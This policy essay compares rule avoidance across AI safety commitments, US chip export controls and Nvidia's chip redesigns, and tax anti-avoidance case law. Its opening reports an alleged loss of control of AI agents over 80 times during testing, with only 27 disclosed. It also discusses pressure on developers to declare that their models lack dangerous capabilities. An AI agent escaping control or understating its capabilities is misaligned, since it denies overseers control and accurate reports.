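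In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The office also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

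The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state does not have to show that OpenAI released anything or that a model passed a compute threshold. An assurance about safe testing can be misleading whichever policy contains it. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, but the state is also asking for court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

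### Anthropic's revision and the case for flexible promises

Sears had to give up business lending to escape the legal definition of a bank, but a company that writes its own safety rules can avoid an obligation by changing the definition that triggers it.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that it would put particular safeguards in place or pause if a model reached certain levels of ability. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause development when Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

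Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for dropping the pause. He wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but it is a real weakness of strict triggers that a company measures for itself. The more a positive result would hurt the company, the stronger the temptation not to find one. Dropping the pause reduces that temptation, but it also gives up much of the protection the measurement was meant to provide.

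There is a good general case for letting companies revise their promises. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would still be informative three years later, and a company that could never correct a bad threshold would have had reason to promise very little. *Trust but Verify* explains that California let developers design their own risk practices because they hold much of the technical expertise. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards.

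Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the standards but doesn't think the companies should either. She points to accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees it. A similar arrangement for AI would stop a developer from rewriting its own trigger, but the same board wrote the expected-loss rule that banks avoided by selling a small part of the risk.

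A company has the weakest case for revising a rule when the rule is about to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. OpenAI now promises to publish such a log within 30 days of a material update. That would let a company relax a threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 5 June, and tell the public about the change at the end of the month.

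## Export controls on AI chips and rented computing power

Chip exports are an unusually clear case of an AI company making a technical choice to avoid a rule. After the United States published performance limits on the chips China could buy freely, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, openly designed new chips to fall just below the limits. The US government responded several times over the next four years, first tightening the limits and later relaxing them.

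### The two limits of October 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would refuse most applications. The aim, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

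A rule that banned only military use would have been hard to enforce, because a chip that trains a chatbot can also simulate a missile. Discussing a related control on help for Chinese chipmakers, BIS noted that China's policy of combining civilian and military research makes it harder to tell what a product is for. The chip controls therefore used performance as a proxy for military value.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between the chip and other chips, not counting memory (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The A100's rate was exactly 600 GB/s.

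The second limit mattered for training because developers split a large model across thousands of chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so slow links leave them idle.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers within about a month. It had the same processing score as the A100, but its links ran at 400 GB/s. In 2023 Nvidia added the H800, a version of its newer H100. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing limit, but didn't need a licence because its links also ran at 400 GB/s.

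BIS had anticipated software workarounds, so its limit covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate. Nvidia therefore could not sell an ordinary A100 with a software lock that customers might remove, and instead slowed the links permanently.

Developers could partly make up for the slower links with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using a program that scheduled calculations to run while the chips exchanged data.

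### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 BIS removed the link speed limit. Export Compliance Daily quotes its explanation that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. The new test used two measures:

- *Total processing performance* (TPP) is essentially the old processing score.
- *Performance density* is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

A chip was now subject to control if it met any of these conditions:

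| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density measure prevents a company from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. Nvidia could have split the H100 design into four chips, each with a TPP just under 4,000, and let customers connect them. But each chip would have had the same density as the H100, about 19, and so would still have needed a licence.

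Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met none of the four conditions. Its processing performance was about 15% of the H100's. But BIS no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s. The H20 also read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's 3,350 GB/s.

Memory speed matters most when a model is answering requests, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each token it produces. The H20 was a poor chip for training, but its fast memory made it very good for inference, which means running a finished model. Models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve when they reason for longer, made inference more valuable. Nvidia chose the H20's specifications to stay under the limits, but the growing importance of inference was drift, not an attempt to get around the rule.

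Each correction also burdened exporters. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes a commenter's concern that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that other companies might stop legitimate sales out of caution. BIS disagreed, but said it had simplified the calculations.

### The H20 licence and the reversals

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly on stock and purchase commitments for the H20, which it had designed for the Chinese market.

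The government soon changed course. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits. Among other conditions, the rule caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers and requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

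| Date | Limit | Nvidia chip | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence at a score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A800 | 4,992 and 400 GB/s |
| October 2022 | Same | H800 | About 15,800 and 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Licence at certain combinations of TPP and density | H20 | 2,368 and about 2.9 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 and chips matching its memory or link speed | H20 | 4,000 GB/s memory and 900 GB/s links |
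| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and memory of 6,500 GB/s | H200 | About 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s |

The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance, yet the government made it possible to sell the H200 nine months after restricting the H20. Exporters still need a licence for the H200, but they now have a reasonable chance of getting one. A regulator can thus keep a trigger and still change most of its effect by changing how it decides licence applications.

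As of December 2026, the United States still requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and bars sales of its most advanced chips there. The largest recent change concerns chips that never enter China.

### Renting chips in another country

Suppose BIS won't license a shipment of 2,000 H100s to a laboratory in Shanghai. A Malaysian company buys the chips, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to the laboratory over the internet. The laboratory can train the same model it would have trained at home, but it receives only the results of calculations, and no chip enters China. Similarly, users of a hosted GPL program never receive a copy of it.

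For years US export rules generally allowed customers abroad to rent computing power remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. In 2009 hardly anyone foresaw that rented chips would be used to train powerful AI models, so the gap arose because the technology changed after the rule was set. Chinese companies began using it to avoid the controls after 2022, when they could no longer buy the best chips, though some of them would have rented anyway because it is cheaper than building a data centre.

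The US House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the gap by extending export controls to remote access. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). As of mid-November 2026, the bill had not become law.

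### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued a rule on 16 November without waiting for the Senate, and the rule took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a total TPP of more than 12 million to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based there also count. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 758 H100s, and the Malaysian company would need a licence to rent out 2,000 of them. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later, even if its owner had no part in the original export.

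A laboratory with only 758 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's main training run for V3 in about five months, or faster with newer training methods. The run took DeepSeek a little under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing score as H100s.

A laboratory might also rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. That would probably cover a provider that joined its sites to train one model, but it is less clear that it would cover unrelated providers, each running separate experiments for the same customer.

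The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these do not pose the same national security threat. That may be true, but a social media company can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. The exemption fits the rule's purpose better than a blanket ban would, but it is harder for BIS to check.

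BIS still had to base its rule on the movement of chips, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements can be contested. An explicit power over remote access, as in Lawler's bill, would give BIS a firmer legal basis.

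The export rule apparently doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because the chips stay in the United States. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed the Cloud Security Act to address such rentals. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". But the bill would only allow US cloud providers to report suspected misuse, not require them to.

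### Listed companies and their subsidiaries

Some export controls depend on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a security risk, and exporters need a licence to sell them controlled goods. For many years a listing covered only the legal entity it named, so if a listed company set up a subsidiary to buy the same goods, the subsidiary was not automatically covered, though its ownership was a reason for exporters to be careful.

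The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended these controls to any company that listed entities own by 50% or more. It added their holdings together, so it covered a subsidiary in which two listed companies each held 25%. A listed company with 60% could still avoid the rule by selling 11% to a friendly investor, and keep control with its remaining 49%. BIS treated a significant minority stake only as a warning sign that required further checks.

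The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China made a similar concession at the same time, suspending its controls on 16 American organisations for another two months. BIS had already written the correction, but the government suspended it to keep the truce.

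The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is and whether or not it is listed. But if a founder from Shanghai moves a company's headquarters to Singapore and holds the shares personally, there may be no Chinese parent company. Under the November rule, data centres and chip exporters are asked to check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, which should help if they check carefully.

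### Redesign, rental and smuggling

Nvidia sold the A800, H800 and H20 openly, and exporters could show from the specifications that the chips needed no licence. Smuggling an H100 into China, by contrast, is evasion. The limits still work as written in that case, because they identify the H100 as a chip that needs a licence. The remedy for smuggling is better enforcement, since a new performance limit would not stop a false customs declaration.

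Renting out computing power and smuggling chips can be hard to separate within one business. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally lawful before November 2026. US officials also suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through its territory to Malaysia.

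The November rule addresses smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS can therefore question many buyers before the chips leave, instead of trying to trace them afterwards.

### Disagreement over whether the limits worked

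Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, thinks China has been exploiting "dangerous export control loopholes" for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). On this view, the A800 and H800 got around the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek's V3 shows what Chinese developers could do with chips they had bought lawfully.

The sale of weaker chips to China can reasonably be defended. Any performance limit leaves some chips on sale, and BIS said in 2023 that it had aimed for a calibrated approach that would not unduly interfere with trade. If it aimed to deny China the best chips while American companies kept selling weaker ones, then a weaker chip designed for China is an intended result of the rule. Nvidia has also argued that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

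That defence works much better for the H20 than for the A800 and H800. A laboratory would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100, so the 2023 limits were a real handicap for training. The 2022 limits only reduced the link speed of the chips Nvidia's customers could buy, and BIS decided a year later that this was not enough. BIS warned in 2023 that even a six-month delay in its original rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Replacing the link limit took about a year, and until then Chinese buyers could stock up on A800s and, from 2023, H800s.

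It is harder to measure how much the controls as a whole have slowed Chinese AI. Laboratories there have used weaker chips, chips bought before each new rule, rented chips and probably some smuggled ones. A strong Chinese model therefore does not prove that the performance limits failed, because its developer may have trained it on chips the limits could not control.

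## General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

When Nvidia slowed the links between its chips to stay under the 2022 export limit, the US government had to write a new limit, which took a year. In a similar situation, many tax authorities can use a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) to cancel the benefit of an arrangement that fits the wording of a tax law but defeats its purpose. Courts have argued over this idea for about ninety years, so tax law offers a long record of how purpose-based rules work in practice.

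### Two judgments from the 1930s

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another company, Monitor Securities. If her company had given her the Monitor shares directly, she would have owed US tax on a dividend. Instead, in September 1928, she created a new company, Averill, had her old company transfer the Monitor shares to it, and received Averill's own shares. Six days after creating Averill, she dissolved it, took the Monitor shares and sold them. She reported only a capital gain, which the law taxed at a lower rate.

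The statute exempted shares that an owner received in a "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets to a company controlled by the same shareholders. The transfer to Averill met that definition. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court nevertheless held that Gregory owed the tax on a dividend. The Court asked whether what she had done, apart from the tax motive, was what the statute intended. It concluded that it was not, because Averill had never had any business except passing the shares to Gregory.

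Britain's House of Lords took nearly the opposite approach in the Duke of Westminster's case, reported in 1936. The Duke could not deduct his servants' wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments he was bound by deed to make. He signed deeds promising his gardener and other employees regular sums for seven years, whether or not they kept working for him. He let them know he expected them to stay and to accept only enough extra pay to bring the total up to their usual wages. The judges allowed the deduction because, in law, the payments were what the deeds said they were. Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax.

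The American judges also accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but the two courts disagreed about whether a transaction that matches the words of a tax provision can still fall outside it.

### The American, British and Canadian rules

American courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress put into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). According to NTUF's *Tenth Circuit Liberty Global Decision Unfortunately Supports Broad Interpretation of Economic Substance*, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than cutting tax. A taxpayer that fails either test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if it did not disclose the transaction properly. Liability for the penalty is strict, so a lawyer's advice that the plan was sound is no defence.

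Congress told courts to apply this test only where the doctrine is "relevant", but didn't define that word. The test needs some limit because Congress often uses tax breaks to encourage things people would not otherwise do. A company may build a wind farm only because of a tax credit. If a court applied the two requirements to every transaction, it could deny the credit to the companies Congress wanted to attract.

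In the 1980s, British judges began to give more weight to purpose when interpreting tax statutes, and in 2013 Parliament added a General Anti-Abuse Rule. According to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, an arrangement comes within the rule if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of its main purposes. The tax authority, HMRC, must then show that the arrangement is abusive. Under the "double reasonableness" test, it is abusive only if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The taxpayer therefore wins if a sensible person could consider the scheme reasonable, even if the judge does not.

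The statute requires courts to consider whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement exploits a shortcoming in the law. HMRC generally can't use the rule until it has referred the arrangement, or an equivalent one, to an advisory panel. Three members of the panel study each case. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* explains that a court must consider their opinion but need not follow it.

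In one early case, a Mr A owed £460,000 to a company he wholly owned. Britain taxes such loans because an owner could otherwise take profits as a "loan" and never repay it. If the company had paid him a dividend to clear the debt, he would have owed income tax on the dividend. Instead, an arrangement sent £500,000 through offshore trusts and cancelled out the loan. Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) reports the panel's view that this was not a reasonable course of action.

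Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, section 245 of its Income Tax Act, dates from 1988. In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada described the cycle that led to it: tax advisers found a gap, Parliament wrote a more complicated rule to close it, and the new rule created more gaps. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue was $1.2 billion below the first forecasts, which officials blamed largely on companies' unexpected use of old losses.

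A Canadian court applies section 245 in three steps:

1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Was there an avoidance transaction? Until 2024 this meant one that the taxpayer had not carried out primarily for genuine non-tax purposes.
3. Was the transaction abusive? The court works out why Parliament enacted the provisions that the taxpayer relied on, then asks whether the result frustrates that rationale.

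The taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit and prove any non-tax purpose, but the government has to prove clear abuse.

Parliament strengthened the rule with amendments that apply from 2024. A transaction can now be an avoidance transaction if one of its main purposes was to obtain a tax benefit. A serious lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse. Parliament also added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit and gave the authority three more years to reassess, but a taxpayer can avoid both by disclosing the transaction.

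| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of motive | No substantial purpose apart from tax | Tax advantage was a main purpose | Tax benefit was one of the main purposes |
| Further test | No meaningful change in economic position | Nobody could reasonably think it reasonable | Result frustrates the provision's rationale |
| Outside opinion before court | None | Advisory panel | None |
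| Penalty | 20%, or 40% if undisclosed | Up to 60% | 25% if undisclosed |

In the United States, a transaction is defeated if it fails either requirement, while in Britain and Canada the tax authority has to succeed on both tests.

### Deans Knight: the trigger

A company that loses $10 million one year and earns $10 million the next has made nothing overall, so it would be harsh to tax it on the second year alone. Canada therefore lets a company carry business losses back three years or forward twenty. This creates a market, because a failed company may have large losses but no income to set against them, and a profitable business would gladly pay for the deductions.

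In 1958 Parliament tried to stop people from buying companies for their tax losses. A company could no longer use its past losses to reduce its tax if it had dropped the business that made them and people who had owned no shares at the end of the earlier year had since acquired more than half. One adviser soon pointed out that a buyer could avoid the rule by purchasing a single share before that year ended. Parliament changed the trigger in 1963 to an acquisition of control. Buyers later relied on contractual rights to acquire shares, and Parliament extended the trigger to cover those rights.

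By 2007, section 111(5) made the losses lapse if a person or group acquired control of the company, unless the company carried on the same or a similar business. "Control" meant owning enough voting shares to elect a majority of the directors. Lawyers call this *de jure* control, as opposed to *de facto* control, which can come from influence alone.

Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling Canadian company that researched drugs and food additives, had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits. In November 2007 it had enough cash for six months. Its finance chief had told the board that a buyer might pay 4 to 4.5 cents per dollar of these tax benefits. Forbes reached an agreement with Matco, a venture capital company, and they proceeded as follows:

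1. Forbes became the subsidiary of a new parent, Newco, and moved its assets and debts there. The tax benefits stayed behind in what was now an empty company.
2. Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture, a loan it could convert into shares. The shares would carry 35% of the votes but 79% of the equity.
3. Matco promised Newco at least $800,000 for its remaining shares. Newco could keep them, and would still get the money if no chance to sell arose.
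4. Matco looked for a profitable business to put into the company. It found Deans Knight Capital Management, a fund manager that wanted to buy high-yield debt cheaply after the 2008 financial crisis.
5. The company took the name Deans Knight Income Corporation and raised just over $100 million from the public in March 2009.
6. It deducted nearly $65 million of the old tax benefits from 2009 to 2012.

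Matco never held a majority of the votes, so both sides accepted that nobody had acquired control. But the agreement gave Matco most of what control would have brought.

| What a controlling shareholder can do | What Matco obtained by contract |
|---|---|
| Choose the directors | Newco had to try to install one Matco nominee, then replace the other two directors once a new business arrived |
| Direct the company | The company could do almost nothing without Matco's consent except consider Matco's proposal |
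| Decide on dividends | The company could not declare any without Matco's consent |

If every shareholder had signed the agreement, it might have counted as part of the company's constitution and given Matco *de jure* control. Matco's managing director prevented this by buying 100 shares through a holding company that didn't sign.

### Deans Knight: the judgment

The government denied the deductions. The Tax Court found that the parties had acted mainly to avoid tax but had not abused section 111(5), and the Federal Court of Appeal disagreed. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the company by seven votes to one.

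Justice Malcolm Rowe, for the majority, separated how section 111(5) works from why Parliament enacted it. The provision was meant to stop unrelated parties from acquiring a company in order to use its losses against another business's income, for the benefit of new shareholders. Voting control was only a "rough proxy" for that concern. Ministers had expressed much the same concern in early speeches. In 1963 the finance minister complained of "trafficking in the shares" of companies that had given up their businesses.

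Rowe then compared that rationale with the result. The company had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only the tax benefits connected it to Forbes. In theory it could have refused Matco's proposal, but Rowe concluded that it was not really free to do so, because Newco would then have lost the $800,000 when it badly needed money.

His judgment also explains why Parliament might keep a proxy it knows is rough. A *de facto* test could catch a lender that had great influence over a struggling company but never used it. Voting control is clearer and works for most transactions, which have nothing to do with tax. Parliament could use it partly because the GAAR was available as a last resort. The ruling left the voting test in place, so a company without an avoidance transaction can still rely on it.

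Justice Suzanne Côté dissented. In her view, Parliament had known the difference between the two kinds of control since at least 1988, when it put a *de facto* test into other provisions but not into section 111(5). The Supreme Court had confirmed the voting test in 1998. She thought that when Parliament carefully covers some cases and leaves out others, a court should usually assume the omission was deliberate. She also criticised the majority's "functional equivalent" of control, which she said had no known boundaries.

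Côté would have sided with the company even on Rowe's account of the purpose. The Tax Court had accepted testimony that Newco believed it had a real choice about selling its shares, and she saw Matco as a go-between that had not used the losses itself. Her point about Matco is her weakest, because the public investors who did benefit were also new shareholders.

The majority has the better reading of Parliament's wishes. Parliament had tightened the trigger whenever buyers got round it, which it would be unlikely to do if it had decided to tolerate the trade. But Côté was right that the decision leaves later taxpayers with less certainty. Rowe wrote that not every deal falling short of voting control is abusive, but he gave no general way to tell which ones are. *Blurred Lines*, a comment by Ding and Lubetsky (2023) in the *Canadian Tax Journal*, describes the case as paving the way to a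 "results-driven" GAAR.

### Alta Energy: a purpose the court could not find

Eighteen months earlier, in *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg S.A.R.L.* (2021), Côté had written for the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada and Rowe had dissented. Two American firms had set up a business to develop oil and gas in Canada. In 2012 they restructured it so that a new Luxembourg company, Alta Luxembourg, owned the Canadian subsidiary. The next year Alta Luxembourg sold the subsidiary's shares at a gain of more than $380 million, and it did no other business afterwards. The parties had arranged for the sale money to be paid elsewhere, so Alta Luxembourg never received it.

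Canada's treaty with Luxembourg exempted such gains from Canadian tax if the shares' value came mainly from Canadian land or other immovable property in which the company carried on its business. Both sides agreed that the restructuring was an avoidance transaction and produced a tax benefit. The government argued that the restructuring was also abusive, because Alta Luxembourg had no real economic connection with Luxembourg.

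Justice Côté, writing for a majority of six, found no such requirement in the treaty's purpose. Canada had offered the exemption to attract investment, and the investment had come. Companies that exist only to claim treaty benefits were well known when the two countries negotiated. The treaty denied benefits to certain Luxembourg holding companies but had no safeguard against such companies using this exemption. The majority saw this as a bargain that Canada had made knowingly and now regretted.

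Rowe and two colleagues thought the treaty was meant to give each country the right to tax the income with which it had the closest economic ties, and that a company with no real ties to Luxembourg defeated that aim. They also saw no reason Canada should have to negotiate a specific exclusion when it already had the GAAR.

A court can use an anti-avoidance rule to protect only a purpose it can identify, and a comparable clause in an AI law would have the same limit. In *Deans Knight*, the judges had speeches and amendments going back to 1958, nearly all directed against trade in losses. The treaty in *Alta Energy* was a compromise between two governments that wanted investment as well as tax revenue. Justice Rowe distinguished the cases on roughly this ground in *Deans Knight*, saying that Canada had accepted a trade-off in the treaty but Parliament had never accepted trade in losses.

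The 2024 amendments might help the government in a case like *Alta Energy*, since a company with no other business or investments may well lack economic substance. But that would only tend to indicate abuse, and the taxpayer could still win if a court again found that Canada had agreed to exempt such companies.

### When the American doctrine is "relevant"

On 21 April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on the codified economic substance doctrine, according to McElroy, Forst and colleagues in *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*. The case arose from a 2017 tax reform that let American companies deduct dividends from foreign subsidiaries and created a new tax on some of those subsidiaries' profits. For some subsidiaries, the deduction and the tax took effect at different times. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District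 Court economic substance doctrine* describes how the telecommunications group Liberty Global used this gap.

In 2018 Liberty Global carried out a restructuring called Project Soy. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* says it was meant to move a foreign subsidiary out from under its American parent without incurring US tax. The restructuring generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings, and the company claimed the new deduction for them. In 2019 the Treasury tried to close the gap with a regulation that applied retroactively to 2018. A court struck the regulation down because the Treasury had issued it without the required public consultation, so the government turned to the economic substance doctrine.

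The appeals court voted two to one to deny the deduction. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* also reports a 40% penalty. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code to get a benefit Congress did not intend. It judged the plan as a whole, even if some steps were basic business transactions to which the doctrine would not ordinarily apply.

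This brings the American test closer to the Canadian one, because a court must know what Congress intended before deciding whether the doctrine is relevant. It also makes much depend on where the transaction begins and ends, so Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) stresses that companies must define a transaction's scope carefully.

Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) supports the majority and calls the company's steps "farcical". NTUF, a taxpayers' group, filed a brief urging the court to apply the doctrine narrowly and only when clearly needed. Davis Polk sees tension between the decision and a recent Tax Court opinion. Companies outside the Tenth Circuit therefore can't be sure how their courts will interpret "relevant".

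### Evidence on how the rules perform

Canada's government has won four of the six GAAR cases that the Supreme Court has decided.

| Supreme Court of Canada case | Did the GAAR apply? |
|---|---|
| *Canada Trustco* (2005) | No |
| *Mathew* (2005) | Yes |
| *Lipson* (2009) | Yes |
| *Copthorne* (2011) | Yes |
| *Alta Energy* (2021) | No |
| *Deans Knight* (2023) | Yes |

In *Canada Trustco*, the court refused to read "cost" to mean the amount a taxpayer really had at risk. Six cases are too few to give a meaningful win rate, and they are unusual because parties tend to settle the easy cases and lower courts deal with most of the rest. Best (2024), in *GAAR, financial losses and acquisition of control*, describes GAAR decisions as "relatively few", even counting those from lower courts.

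The tax scholar Jinyan Li, whose research Rowe cites, found that specific anti-avoidance rules, such as section 111(5), are among the provisions that Canadian taxpayers have most often abused in GAAR cases. So a specific rule against avoidance may need a more general rule behind it.

Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour* reports that Britain's GAAR Advisory Panel sided with HMRC in each of its first four opinions. The first concerned a company that rewarded employees with gold bullion, and two of the next three involved very similar schemes. The panel doesn't always find an arrangement abusive. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions an opinion on the repayment of an owner's loan that covers when such arrangements may not be abusive. HMRC chooses which cases to send to the panel, so its early wins mostly show that it began with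 extreme schemes.

Deterrence is harder to measure, because an adviser who drops a scheme usually leaves no record of it. Soon after the panel's first opinion, AAT Comment said it was too early to tell whether the rule would deter anyone. It also counted 18 warnings about schemes that HMRC had published since July 2013, so some promoters had not stopped. By 2023–24 avoidance made up a tiny share of Britain's uncollected tax. The GAAR may be partly responsible, but Britain also introduced tougher penalties and demands for early payment over the same period.

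*Deans Knight* offers limited evidence of how the GAAR affects the price of tax benefits. Newco expected about $3.8 million for tax benefits of around $90 million. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) later put the tax at stake at about $21.6 million. Part of the difference probably reflects the risk that the government would challenge the deal, which the company's share prospectus had mentioned. Forbes also needed cash urgently and had no bargaining power. The GAAR may have lowered the price, but it did not stop the deal.

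### Objections to general rules, and the replies

A taxpayer who can count shareholder votes in advance still can't be certain how a court will later interpret a provision's purpose. Deans Knight claimed its first deductions for 2009 and got a final ruling in 2023. Because it had broken no specific rule, the result can feel like a new law applied to old conduct. The American penalty makes this worse because a company may owe it even after taking careful advice on what an undefined word means.

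Rowe replies that the uncertainty falls on a small group, because the Canadian GAAR affects only transactions entered into for tax reasons, and the people who enter into them usually have expert advisers and can judge the risk. The point is fair for Deans Knight, which had warned its investors, but it has weakened a little since 2024, because the lower motive test covers more transactions that also have a real business purpose. Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts (2023), in *Deans Knight*, urged the government to rethink the amendments a week after the judgment. They had represented the Canadian Chamber of Commerce in the case.

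Clearance procedures can remove much of the uncertainty by letting a taxpayer describe a planned transaction to the tax authority and ask for a binding answer before going ahead. Canada's authority gives these advance rulings, including on the GAAR. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ordinarily refuses to rule on whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant. HMRC gives clearances for certain types of transaction but has no procedure for the GAAR. Authorities have a reason to refuse, since a promoter could submit one version of a scheme after another until it learned how far it could go.

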